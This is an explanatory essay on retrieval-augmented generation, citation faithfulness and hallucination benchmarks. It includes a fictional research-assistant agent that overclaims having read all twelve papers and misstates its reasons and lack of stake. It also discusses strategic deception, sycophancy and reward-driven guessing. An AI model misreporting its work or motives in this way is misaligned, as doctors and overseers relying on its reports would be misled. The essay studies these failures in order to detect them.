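# Retrieval grounding and citation requirements as constraints on AI misrepresentation

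## Grounding, citation and three kinds of claim

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text by predicting what is likely to come next. They will answer questions on almost any subject, but they invent some of what they state, such as a court case that never took place, a paper nobody wrote, or a precise but wrong date of birth. To reduce this, developers usually give the model sources to answer from, train it to keep to them, and require citations that a reader can check. How much invention do these measures remove, and do they also reduce false claims a model makes about its own actions, reasons and goals?

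### Why a model can state an invented fact

A language model is first trained to predict the next word in a very large body of text. What it learns is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Its parametric memory is what it can state from those weights with no document in its input. Spelling, grammar and the layout of a reference recur constantly, so the model learns them well, but a particular person's birthday may appear once, in an obituary, or never. The model then learns that a date follows "was born on" without learning which date, and the sentence it writes reads just as smoothly whether the date is right or wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked one model for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the birthday is in autumn.

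Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, make the intuition exact by comparing two tasks. One is generating a valid statement. The other is sorting statements into valid and invalid, from a pile that is half genuine training text and half random error. Any language model can double as a sorter: accept every text to which it assigns a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. It then follows that

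generation error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the texts it accepts and the total that the training distribution gives them. Training on prediction tends to keep δ small. With birthdays, |V|/|E| is also small, since there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. No pattern separates true birthdays from false ones, so the sorter does badly on any it has not seen, and the generator must make errors even if every sentence in the training text was true. In a simplified setting, the rate of invention is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If a fifth of birthdays appear once, we would expect the model to invent at least a fifth of them. Capitals of countries appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

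That describes a model that has had only prediction training. Developers then train it further, partly to suppress fabrication, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the field's scoring methods undermine this effort. Most tests give one point for a right answer and zero for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns zero, so a model maximizes its expected score by always guessing. If each error instead loses t/(1−t) points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. At t = 0.75, the deduction is three points.

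*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two explanations besides the statistical one. The first is training on human approval, because raters prefer answers that agree with them. The second is a proof from computability theory that no language model can be free of invention on every input. This proof is less conclusive than it sounds. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of questions and answers, a calculator, and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never invent anything. However, nobody can build a model that answers every question correctly.

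### What documents and citations add

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies missing content by using software to fetch documents relevant to the question and place them in the model's input before it answers. The model can then copy facts that appeared only once in its training text, or not at all. Grounding means making the answer depend on the supplied evidence and not on the model's memory alone. Retrieval does not guarantee grounding, because a model with the right paper in its input can still answer from its weights.

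A citation requirement asks the model to point to the documents behind its statements. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) write in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that citations do not necessarily prevent hallucination, but they make claims easier to verify. Search also does not remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues note that when a search finds nothing useful, a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" still rewards a made-up answer.

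### Fabrication without deception

Fabrication is stating an invented fact, whatever the cause. Most researchers call it "hallucination". Some papers, such as *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, reserve "confabulation" for cases where a model gives incompatible answers on different attempts because it lacks the knowledge. Misrepresentation is broader and includes any statement or omission that gives a false picture, whether by error or by design. For example, a summary of a drug trial that leaves out side effects misrepresents the trial without fabricating anything. Strategic deception is misrepresentation that serves an aim of the model and that the model has the information to recognise as false or misleading.

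*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the wording of a false answer does not establish why a model gave it. Suppose a model falsely tells a user that strong clinical evidence supports taking a supplement for anxiety. The model may have had no information and produced a likely-sounding sentence. It may have had the negative evidence but gone along with the user's apparent belief because training rewarded agreement. Or it may have an objective that the false belief serves, such as keeping the user engaged. Shi and colleagues consider only the third case strategic, and they ask for functional evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading the recipient as a way to advance it, and selects the output on that basis.

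Definitions of strategic deception differ on whether a model that habitually flatters users qualifies. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) counts falsehood as strategic when it is systematic and explained by an incentive, which can include past training rewards. Habitual flattery is strategic deception by that definition. Shi and colleagues treat most of it as a side effect of training. Their distinction seems more useful for citations, because a rewarded habit will probably continue whether or not anyone can check the answer, while a system with an aim might adapt to the checking.

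The birthday answers are fabrications, and deception isn't needed to explain them. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that the receiver take it as true. They define a model's belief as the answer it gives when nothing pressures it to mislead, provided that answer stays consistent across related questions. A model that gives three different dates in three attempts has no such belief about the birthday, so its answers can't contradict one. The model may still misreport its confidence, and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites evidence that models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty. But overstating confidence is strategic only if it serves an aim, and a trained habit of guessing explains it without one.

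Deception can also occur without fabrication. Shi and colleagues list two other mechanisms, omission and what they call pragmatic distortion, meaning true statements that mislead through framing or selective emphasis. A system could therefore deceive while citing accurately throughout.

The distinction between hallucination and deception matters in practice because the remedies differ. *AI Deception* (2025) lists better calibration (confidence that matches accuracy) and better data as remedies for hallucination, and adversarial testing, causal analysis and governance as remedies for deception.

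### A research assistant and its report

The following example is fictional. A doctor gives an AI research assistant twelve papers on a new drug and asks which trial deserves the most weight. The assistant is an agent, a model that can act through tools, and here the tools let it search for files and open them. It reports:

> The main trial enrolled 412 patients [1]. I read all twelve papers. I preferred this trial because it was larger. I have no stake in the outcome.

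The enrolment figure is a claim about the outside world, and the doctor can check it by opening paper [1] and looking for the number. Retrieval, grounding and citation are all meant for claims like this.

No paper in the folder describes what the assistant did that afternoon, so "I read all twelve papers" has to be checked against the execution record, the log of the agent's tool calls and their results kept by the software around the model. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, count content as read when it enters the agent's context through a tool call, so a file name in a directory listing is not enough. If the log contains text from only nine papers, the assistant has overclaimed, whatever its motives, because it has reported work that the record shows it did not do. Unlike in the birthday example, the model had what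 it needed to get the sentence right, since, as Smyth and colleagues observe, the tool records are already in the agent's context. That meets half of the definition of strategic deception and leaves the other half, the aim, open. The log shows what text reached the model, but not how the model interpreted it.

"I preferred this trial because it was larger" mixes different kinds of claim. A reader can confirm from the papers that the trial was larger and see the preference in the report, but neither source shows that size was the reason. The real reason may be that paper [1] came first in the folder or had the most upbeat abstract. The assistant may have left a reasoning trace, the text a model writes as its working before the final answer, and the trace may mention size. But the trace is another statement from the same model, so it needs checking too. The doctor's technical staff could test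 the reason indirectly by swapping the enrolment figures between papers, running the review again, and seeing whether the preference follows the figures. If it doesn't, the stated reason is doubtful. If it does, size mattered, at least in that run.

"I have no stake in the outcome" is harder still. Shi and colleagues describe four ways to look for strategic deception, all indirect:

- comparing behaviour when the incentive to deceive changes
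- inspecting the reasoning trace for planning
- checking stated intentions against later actions
- probing the model's internal representations for a gap between what it represents as true and what it outputs

They also hold that a model misstates its objectives only in strategic deception, since a system must have goals before it can misreport them. The example suggests that a model could also do this without planning to deceive. The assistant could have picked up its "no stake" sentence from the conflict-of-interest statements in medical papers, while training had left it with a bias towards positive results. The sentence would then give the doctor a false picture of the model's objectives.

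### Four questions about a citation

The "[1]" after the enrolment figure can fail in several ways. Wallat and colleagues say a good citation is correct, appropriate, comprehensive and faithful, and they treat references to non-existent documents as a separate failure. This gives four questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, whether it is suitable and tells the whole story, and whether the AI based its answer on it.

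The easiest claim to check is that a cited source exists, usually by searching for its title. Models without retrieval invent references for the same reason they invent birthdays, because they have seen the format many times in training even though the details of any particular paper rarely appeared.

A source supports a claim when the source, read fairly, states or entails it. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) turn this into a test that an ordinary reader can apply. A source P supports a statement s if a generic hearer would affirm "According to P, s". The statement must first make sense on its own, so "it enrolled 412 patients" has to be rewritten to name the trial. Entailment may take a step or two of reasoning. A passage that gives George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album supports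 the claim that he was 25 when it came out, even without mentioning his age. Researchers score whole answers with two measures based on this relation. Citation recall is the share of statements needing evidence that are fully supported by their citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that help support the statement they are attached to.

Support is a relation between two texts, and Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave factual truth and source quality to other checks. If paper [1] contains a misprint, the assistant's claim can be fully supported and still be wrong. Or paper [1] might be an early conference abstract, and the final publication might add that 150 of the 412 patients dropped out. A correct number from a real source would then mislead the doctor. Citations can also be in the wrong places. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a question about how long a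 character in a novel spends in a coma. The response has citations for the book's title, which the questioner already knew, but none for the answer, "three months".

The fourth question is whether a citation is faithful, meaning that the source supports the claim and also influenced the model in producing it. Wallat and colleagues set three conditions: the model must have retrieved the document, the document must support the statement, and it must have had a causal effect on the statement. They use the term post-rationalization for cases where the model answers first and then attaches a source that fits but that it did not use. In their example, a model says the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document that says so. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have known the answer from training and picked a document that agreed. The output is identical, so a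 reader who has both the answer and the document cannot tell which happened. Similarly, the doctor who finds 412 in paper [1] can confirm how many patients the trial reported, but the "[1]" also implies that the assistant got the number from that paper, which, like "because it was larger", is a claim that no document can check.

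## How retrieval works and how much fabrication it removes

Before the doctor's assistant can cite paper [1] for the figure of 412 patients, software has to find the passage containing that number and give it to the model. The software could perhaps include all twelve papers in the folder, but Wikipedia, a court archive or the web is too large for that. It then has to select passages, and the model can ground its answer only in those.

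### From documents to an answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut every article in a copy of Wikipedia into 100-word chunks, 21 million in all. A model called an encoder turned each chunk into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The encoder was trained to give similar vectors to a question and a passage that answers it. The researchers computed the chunk vectors in advance and stored them in an index.

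A second encoder turns each question into a vector of the same length. The software scores a chunk by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products; a higher total means a closer match. Scoring all 21 million chunks for every question would be slow, so the software uses an approximate search that finds the best matches without checking most of the chunks. It keeps the top k chunks (Lewis and colleagues trained with k set to 5 or 10) and joins each one to the question. The generator, the language model that writes the answer, reads the combined text.

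The probability that the system gives a particular answer is then

p(y|x) ≈ Σ p(z|x) · p(y|x, z), summed over the top k chunks z

Here x is the question, y is the answer and z is one retrieved chunk. The retriever gives each chunk a weight, p(z|x), proportional to the exponential of the chunk's score, so a small lead in score becomes a larger lead in weight. p(y|x, z) is the generator's probability for the answer given the question and that chunk. The formula is approximate (≈) because the sum ignores every chunk outside the top k.

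Suppose the question is how many patients the trial enrolled, and k is 2. Chunk A contains the correct number, 412, and scores 5, while chunk B describes a different trial and scores 4. Their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. If the generator gives "412" a probability of 0.9 given A and 0.1 given B, the total is 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.1, or about 0.68. Including the chunk from the wrong trial therefore lowers the probability of the correct answer by about a quarter, from 0.9 to 0.68.

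Lewis and colleagues trained the system on pairs of questions and answers, without labels showing which chunk was the right one. They adjusted the question encoder and the generator together to make correct answers more probable, and kept the chunk vectors fixed. They also showed that swapping in a different index updates what the system can answer without retraining.

A generator still draws on its parametric memory when it has retrieved documents. Lewis and colleagues studied a variant of the system that reweighs the retrieved chunks for each word or part of a word, and tracked the weights as it wrote a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway. A chunk mentioning *The Sun Also Rises* had the most weight when the system produced "Sun". After the first word of the title, the weights evened out, which suggests that it no longer mattered which document the generator was reading. The same generator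 could complete the title from "The Sun" without any documents. So the document seems to have determined which book was named, and memory supplied the rest of the title.

Current systems have changed most of these parts. Many add a reranker, a model that reads each retrieved chunk alongside the question and reorders the candidates. They also usually put all the remaining chunks into a single prompt. The model reads these chunks together, so the weighted sum no longer applies and no formula sets how much each one counts.

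Search agents go further, because the model writes its own queries and decides when to stop. In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) describe one they built to check claims against the web. A planning model writes a query and receives five results. The agent typically opens up to two web pages and one PDF, and the planner then either stops or searches again with a better query, for at most five rounds. The agent cuts the opened pages into blocks and uses vectors to pick the most relevant ones, up to about 1,500 words. The 2020 pipeline is therefore one step within the agent. Unlike a single-pass system, an agent can recover from a bad first query, but it can also stop too early.

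### Where the pipeline fails

For *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025), Leung, Belbahri and colleagues built a pipeline like those used in industry, with chunking, retrieval, reranking and generation. They ran it on 3,108 English questions about finance, law and medicine. An automatic grader marked 832 of the answers (27%) as wrong. They then sorted the errors into 16 types by the first stage to fail.

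Chunking can separate a fact from the words that identify it. When asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, the system missed a chunk explaining that "the country" faces the part of the Pacific where most typhoons form, because the chunk did not include the name "Philippines". A chunk reading "it enrolled 412 patients" would be just as hard to find if the trial's name were in the previous chunk.

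Retrieval often fails when a question has two parts. For a question about the financing of two companies, every top-ranked chunk was about only one of them. Even when retrieval finds the right chunk, reranking can discard it. In a question about which of two defendants received the longer sentence, the software retrieved the chunk giving H. Price's eight-year sentence but ranked it too low to pass to the model. The model answered that G. Torres's four-year sentence was longer, while noting that its documents did not mention Price's sentence.

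A model can generate false statements even when its prompt contains the right text. For example, when asked to summarize a patient's medical history, one model reported Parkinson's disease, although the patient had been generally healthy before his symptoms began.

| Stage | Typical failure | Share of 832 errors, automatic labels | Share of 377 errors, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunking | A cut separates a fact from the name or context it needs | 29% | 20% |
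| Retrieval | The search misses the relevant chunk | 31% | 43% |
| Reranking | The relevant chunk ranks too low to reach the model | 7% | 12% |
| Generation | The model misreads, omits or invents | 33% | 25% |

The human labels come from a sample that Leung and colleagues checked by hand. The automatic and human labels agree on the stage only 57.8% of the time, so the shares are rough. In both sets, most errors occur before the generator, about two thirds by the automatic labels and three quarters by the human ones. A better language model alone would leave many of these errors in place, because it still wouldn't receive the text it needed.

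Only 34 of the 832 errors, about 4%, were automatically labeled "fabricated content", and Leung and colleagues conclude that fabrication is relatively rare in this setting. I would give the 4% figure less weight than they do if the report's broader definition of fabrication applies, because their label covers only answerable questions where the first failure came at the generation stage.

Several answers classified under other labels are also invented. When asked which stock exchange lists a company called Retail Emporium, the model answered "The New York Stock Exchange" because highly ranked but irrelevant chunks mentioned New York. The documents did not contain the answer, but Leung and colleagues count this as a reranking error. The 4% is closer to the share of errors in which the model invented an answer despite having the information it needed.

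Leung and colleagues then repaired the early stages by splitting documents at sentence boundaries instead of at fixed lengths, fetching more chunks, and passing more of them to the model. Total errors fell from 832 to 534, which raised the share of correct answers from 73.3% to 82.8%. Missed retrievals fell by nearly half, but cases of fabricated content rose from 34 to 53. This increase may be noise, because the automatic labels match human ones on the exact error type only 40.3% of the time. Some of the new cases may also be questions that previously failed earlier in the pipeline. Either way, better retrieval did not visibly reduce fabrication when the model already had the right text.

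### Irrelevant, missing and conflicting passages

A grounded system should decline to answer when the documents do not contain the answer, but the 2020 system was not designed to do so. On one standard question set, Lewis and colleagues found that it gave the right answer in 11.8% of cases where no retrieved chunk contained it. They present this as an advantage over systems that can only copy an answer from a passage, which would score zero in these cases. But the system did not give the right answer in the other 88%, and a reader who sees only the answer can't tell whether it is right.

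Retrieved passages that are related to a question but insufficient to answer it can lead a model to make convincing errors. In one test, Leung and colleagues asked a model for a company's total liabilities at the end of 2019, which the documents did not give. The model started from $150 million, subtracted an acquisition, a financing round and an investment, added a restructuring, and reported $85 million. In another case, the retrieved text covered a company's activities in 2018 without mentioning fundraising that December, and the model answered that the company had raised no funds that month.

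A document can also contradict what the model remembers. Suppose the model learned from an early abstract that the trial enrolled 400 patients, but the retrieved paper gives 412. The model should follow the paper. If the retrieved page were a parody or a forgery, the model should trust its memory instead, so training it always to defer to documents would fix the first kind of error but cause the second. Leung and colleagues' questions are a poor test of this conflict because they concern companies and court cases that a model is unlikely to know. They attribute only 4 of the 832 errors to over-reliance on memory.

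*From Search to Decision* (2026), a survey of how training shapes information-seeking in language models, calls the problem belief revision. It distinguishes several ways an answer can rely on evidence, and a system can show one without showing another. The answer may change when the evidence changes, it may combine facts from several documents, or the evidence may causally influence the system's decisions along the way.

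Models also weigh conflicting passages in ways that have little to do with the passages' quality. In experiments with controversial questions, models gave more weight to the evidence that came first, and a paraphrase of one argument could shift their answers more than distinct, independent support. Larger models changed their answers less readily. The effect of repetition matters for web search, where ten sites may repeat one press release and a model may respond as if it had ten independent sources.

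AbstentionBench tests whether models decline to answer questions that are underspecified, badly posed or impossible to answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that gpt-5-thinking declined 53% of the time when it should have, compared with 44% for its predecessor, o3. OpenAI also notes that earlier models invented information when a browsing tool was unreliable.

The same card shows that abstention can greatly reduce wrong answers even without any documents. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini without web access answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined about 1%. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined about half, which cut wrong answers by about two thirds, to 26%, while correct answers fell only slightly, to 22%.

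Newer models don't reliably decline to answer more often. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in 2026, ranked first for factual recall on the AA-Omniscience test but 15th for how rarely it gave a wrong answer when it should have admitted ignorance. Anthropic reports that on factual questions without documents, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less than Mythos 5 and gives more correct and more incorrect answers. Knowing more facts and recognizing what one doesn't know appear to be fairly separate abilities.

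Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions to test what prompts them to decline. Some questions were about real but obscure artworks and papers, and others were about invented ones. The models were more likely to decline when the item was invented and more likely to guess when it was real. Fan and colleagues suggest that a real item leaves some trace in the training data, which gives a guess a chance of being right. This fits the argument by Kalai and colleagues that scoring rewards guessing. A partly relevant passage might similarly give the model enough material to guess, when it would have declined after an empty search.

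### Error rates with and without search

The first comparisons favoured retrieval. Lewis and colleagues showed evaluators 452 pairs of quiz clues, in which one clue came from a generator with retrieval and the other from the same kind of generator without it. Evaluators judged the retrieval version more factual in 42.7% of pairs and the other version in 7.1%.

OpenAI's 2025 tests allow a cleaner comparison, because OpenAI ran the same models with browsing on and off. One test, FActScore, asks for biographies of notable people, and a grading model with web access lists the factual claims in each biography and checks them. With browsing on, the error rate fell from 3.7% of claims to 1.0% for gpt-5-thinking and from 24.2% to 5.7% for o3. These results are consistent with the system card's statement that gpt-5-thinking made over five times fewer errors than o3 in both settings.

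Browsing thus removed about three quarters of the errors in each model. Switching from o3 to gpt-5-thinking removed more, about 85% with browsing off, and gpt-5-thinking without browsing made fewer errors than o3 with it. Comparing an old model without search to a new model with search would therefore overstate the effect of retrieval, because some of the improvement comes from the newer model itself.

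Answers to ordinary questions are harder to look up than biographies of notable people. On prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with browsing on, OpenAI found errors in 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims and at least one major error in 4.8% of its responses. For o3, the figures were 12.7% and 22.0%. These rates are approximate because they come from an automatic grader, which human reviewers agreed with on 75% of claims. OpenAI did not report results for the same prompts with browsing off.

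Search has made some older tests too easy to be useful. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking scored 55% without the web, and Fan and colleagues cite 95.1% for it with search. Each SimpleQA question has a single, indisputable short answer, the kind of fact search engines find well. An estimated 3% of the test's reference answers are wrong, so there is almost nothing left to measure. LongFact asks for detailed answers about people, places and concepts, but its topics are so well documented that GPT-5 models get only around 1% of claims wrong from memory, which leaves retrieval little to improve.

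A model with a search tool can still miss about one question in five on tests that require more demanding searches. The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth* reports that GPT-5 scored 77.7% on the search questions in FACTS, a suite of factuality tests, and 55.8% on its questions about remembered facts. Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.8% and 76.4%. The two parts use different questions, so the gap between each model's two scores does not measure the effect of search.

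In 2026 OpenAI switched to comparing each model with the one before it on deliberately difficult prompts. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's factual error rate was roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on factuality-heavy prompts, on conversations that users had flagged for errors, and on medical, legal and financial questions. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna cut errors by over 60% on the medical, legal and financial questions and by roughly 30% on the others.

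OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations that users had flagged, and that it is significantly less likely to repeat the specific error the user complained about. The improvement is largest at low reasoning settings, where the model does little work before answering. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who point out that the Astra card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

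These gains are large, but they can't be attributed to retrieval alone. A 60% reduction could come from better searching, better reading, better memory or more frequent abstention, and OpenAI's comparisons of successive models combine all of these. The 2025 figures with browsing on and off are still a better guide to what search itself contributes, although the models are old.

### A harder test

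HalluHard, the benchmark by Fan and colleagues, uses questions that are difficult even for a model that can search. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the research questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Outside programming, the tested model must attach a citation to each factual claim.

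The search agent described above then looks for the sources of up to five cited claims from each response. If a source exists as described, the agent reads the full text to see whether it contains what the model attributed to it. A claim counts as hallucinated if either check fails. For programming, the judge reads the whole response and looks for packages, imports or functions that do not exist. Fan and colleagues compared the claim checker with two human annotators on more than 120 claims about research papers. It agreed with them 97.0% of the time on whether the reference was right and 87.9% of the time on whether the source supported the content.

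Hallucination rates, in percent, were as follows for the two models tested both ways:

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |

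Search halved the average hallucination rate for Claude and cut it by 29% for GPT. These rates are far above OpenAI's 1.0% on biographies, partly because HalluHard's questions are harder and its grading is stricter. A claim fails if its source supports only part of it, and a legal citation fails if the year or page number is wrong. A rate of 30% therefore does not mean that the model invented 30% of its facts. HalluHard also requires citations, which makes the results without search look worse than they would in an ordinary chat, because the model has to recall exact references from memory.

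Search helped least on legal questions. On those in HalluHard, it lowered Claude's rate by about 12 points, while GPT's rose by two points, a change too small to mean much on at most 1,500 claims. Fan and colleagues took 200 of their legal questions from *Hallucination-Free?*, a 2025 study in which Magesh, Surani and colleagues assessed leading AI legal research tools. Leung and colleagues cite that study as evidence that retrieval systems remain prone to error in practice. Claude and GPT are general-purpose models and were using ordinary web search, so the HalluHard result does not carry over directly to products built on curated legal databases, but it suggests that lawyers cannot assume a system is reliable just because it searches.

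Both models date from late 2025, and developers have released several stronger ones since, so the exact rates are probably out of date. The pattern of which errors search removed may last longer.

### Which fabrications search removes

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues counted two failures separately: references that do not exist or have wrong details, and real references that do not contain what the model attributed to them. Search cut bad references by around four fifths for both models, from 38.6% to 7.0% of claims for Claude and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT. Unsupported content fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT.

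Retrieval is therefore very good at removing citations to papers that don't exist. A paper's title and authors appear on many web pages, so one search result is usually enough to confirm them, but a specific finding may appear only in the full text. Fan and colleagues report that many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open directly from the links they retrieved. A model can therefore find a real paper with a suitable title and still have to guess at its findings. Claude cited encyclopedias more often, while GPT cited research papers more often, and Fan and colleagues think this difference likely explains the gap between their scores. If so, GPT scored worse partly because it chose a more authoritative kind of source that it could not read.

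One of their examples concerns SimpleQA. A model cited the real paper that introduced the test, with the correct details, but described its questions as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". In fact, the paper requires answers that do not change over time. Anyone who checked only that the paper exists would have accepted the claim.

A fabrication can also carry over into later answers, because at each turn the model reads the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier answers. Among the models that Fan and colleagues examined without search, between about 4% and 20% of the wrong references from the first turn reappeared later. Hallucination rates rose in later turns in every domain except programming, where they fell, apparently because the follow-up questions narrowed to fixing particular pieces of code.

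Search helps least with facts that no reachable page contains. Fan and colleagues expect these to remain difficult because new and obscure facts keep appearing. They think unsupported detail will be easier to reduce if models spend more effort finding and reading full documents. But models also misinterpret the documents they retrieve. Of the 832 errors that Leung and colleagues labelled, 178 were misinterpretations, the largest group at the generation stage, and misinterpretation hardly fell when they improved retrieval. In one case, the documents said that one defendant was sentenced to four years and another to five. The model correctly reported the four-year sentence, but for the other defendant it mentioned only his right to appeal within 30 days.

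## Training models to answer from sources

Better retrieval does little to stop a model from misreading its documents or answering without them, so developers also try to change the model's behavior. The simplest way is to tell it in the prompt to use only the supplied text and to say when the answer isn't there, but this often isn't enough. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small model, rarely said "I don't know" even on questions it got wrong, despite being told to say so when uncertain.

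Training changes the model's weights instead. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, a scoring rule gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A model trained this way can surpass the example answers, but it improves only at what the reward measures, so it learns to guess if a lucky guess earns the full reward.

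### Learning from human raters

In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a text-only web browser with commands to search, follow links, scroll and quote. Each time the model quoted a passage, the software saved the passage as a reference. When browsing ended, the model received the question and its saved quotes, and wrote an answer from the quotes.

GPT-3 could not at first use the browser's commands, so people recorded about 6,000 demonstrations, mostly answering questions from a Reddit forum called "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5). GPT-3 learned to imitate these. Raters then compared two answers to the same question, each with its references, about 21,500 times. The researchers used around 16,000 of these comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer a rater would prefer. The references made the rating practical, because checking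 a claim against a quote is much easier than researching the subject.

Developers can use the reward model for reinforcement learning or to pick the best of many attempts. Picking the best of 64 worked better. Raters preferred these answers to the imitation-only model's answers 68% of the time, compared with 58% for answers from the model trained with reinforcement learning. They also preferred the best-of-64 answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, 75% of the answers were true, and 54% were both true and informative.

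But the reward model had learned what raters find convincing, which is not quite the same as good evidence. Nakano and colleagues warn that their procedure encourages models to cherry-pick references, and that citations make remaining errors look more authoritative. In one answer, WebGPT used an unreliable source to claim that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

DeepMind's GopherCite, described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), made the evidence easier to check. Software sent the question to Google Search and gave the 280-billion-parameter model long extracts from the results. The model had to write an answer, a document title and a quote. As the model wrote the quote, the software allowed only text that appeared in the document, so the model could not invent a quote, though it could still choose a bad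 one.

Raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quote was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They also chose the better of two answers. The reward model learned from 33,242 rated pairs. Like the raters, it received the quote without the rest of the document, so its score could not reflect a qualification in the source's next paragraph.

On 115 short factual questions, raters found 80% of answers from the best version of GopherCite both plausible and supported. Answers and evidence that human annotators had picked from Wikipedia scored 83.5%, a difference well within the margin of error. On 121 ELI5 questions, the best version scored 67%. GopherCite could also decline to answer, because the software replaced any answer whose reward score fell below a threshold with "I don't know". With the threshold set so that the system attempted 70% of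 questions, its scores on the questions it attempted rose above 90% for the factual set and above 80% for ELI5. The language model had learned always to answer, and declining depended entirely on the reward model's score.

On TruthfulQA, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. The model answered "wings" when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, and quoted the company's slogan. It answered "burn them" when asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Menick and colleagues point out that if no page says that Red Bull does not make wings grow, the model has nothing to quote for a true answer. The quotation requirement therefore favours a false answer with a supporting quote over a true answer that has none. They also do not claim that the quote explains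 why the model gave its answer, which it writes before the quote.

### Rewards for the right answer

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so most recent methods use automatic checks. *Search-R1* (2025) trains a model to alternate between reasoning and web-style searches over a fixed collection of documents. Its reward is 1 if the final answer exactly matches a reference answer and 0 otherwise. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) calls this the "reference recipe" for search agents.

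This reward depends only on the final answer, so a correct answer earns the same reward whether the model read the right page carefully, found the wrong page, or guessed. In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) describe agents that use only a few of a question's clues, or that reach the right answer through a lucky fabrication. Training then reinforces these methods along with sound ones, which Zhang and colleagues argue makes the agents less robust.

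An answer-only reward also encourages models to guess during training, just as Kalai and colleagues found that tests do. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares two reward schemes and shows how to remove this incentive. Suppose the doctor asks how many patients dropped out of the trial. The correct number is 150, but the retrieved passages give only indirect evidence of it.

| Response | Two-level reward | Three-level reward |
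|---|---|---|
| "150" (correct) | +1 | +1 |
| "90" (wrong) | −1 | −1 |
| "The documents don't say" | −1 | 0 |

If the model's chance of being right is p, a guess scores p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1), or 2p − 1, on average under both schemes. At 30% confidence, that is −0.4, which is better than the −1 for abstaining under the two-level scheme but worse than the 0 for abstaining under the three-level scheme. Guessing is better at any confidence above zero under the two-level scheme, but only above 50% under the three-level scheme.

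The three-level reward is the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues with the threshold t set at 0.5. To raise the threshold to 0.75, a developer could increase the deduction for an error, or keep it at one point and give half a point for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues want test writers to state the threshold in each question, so that the same model can answer more or less cautiously depending on the setting. They also want mainstream tests to adopt this scoring. Of ten popular tests they reviewed, nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A developer who trains with a three-level reward but uses those tests to choose between models may still pick one that guesses.

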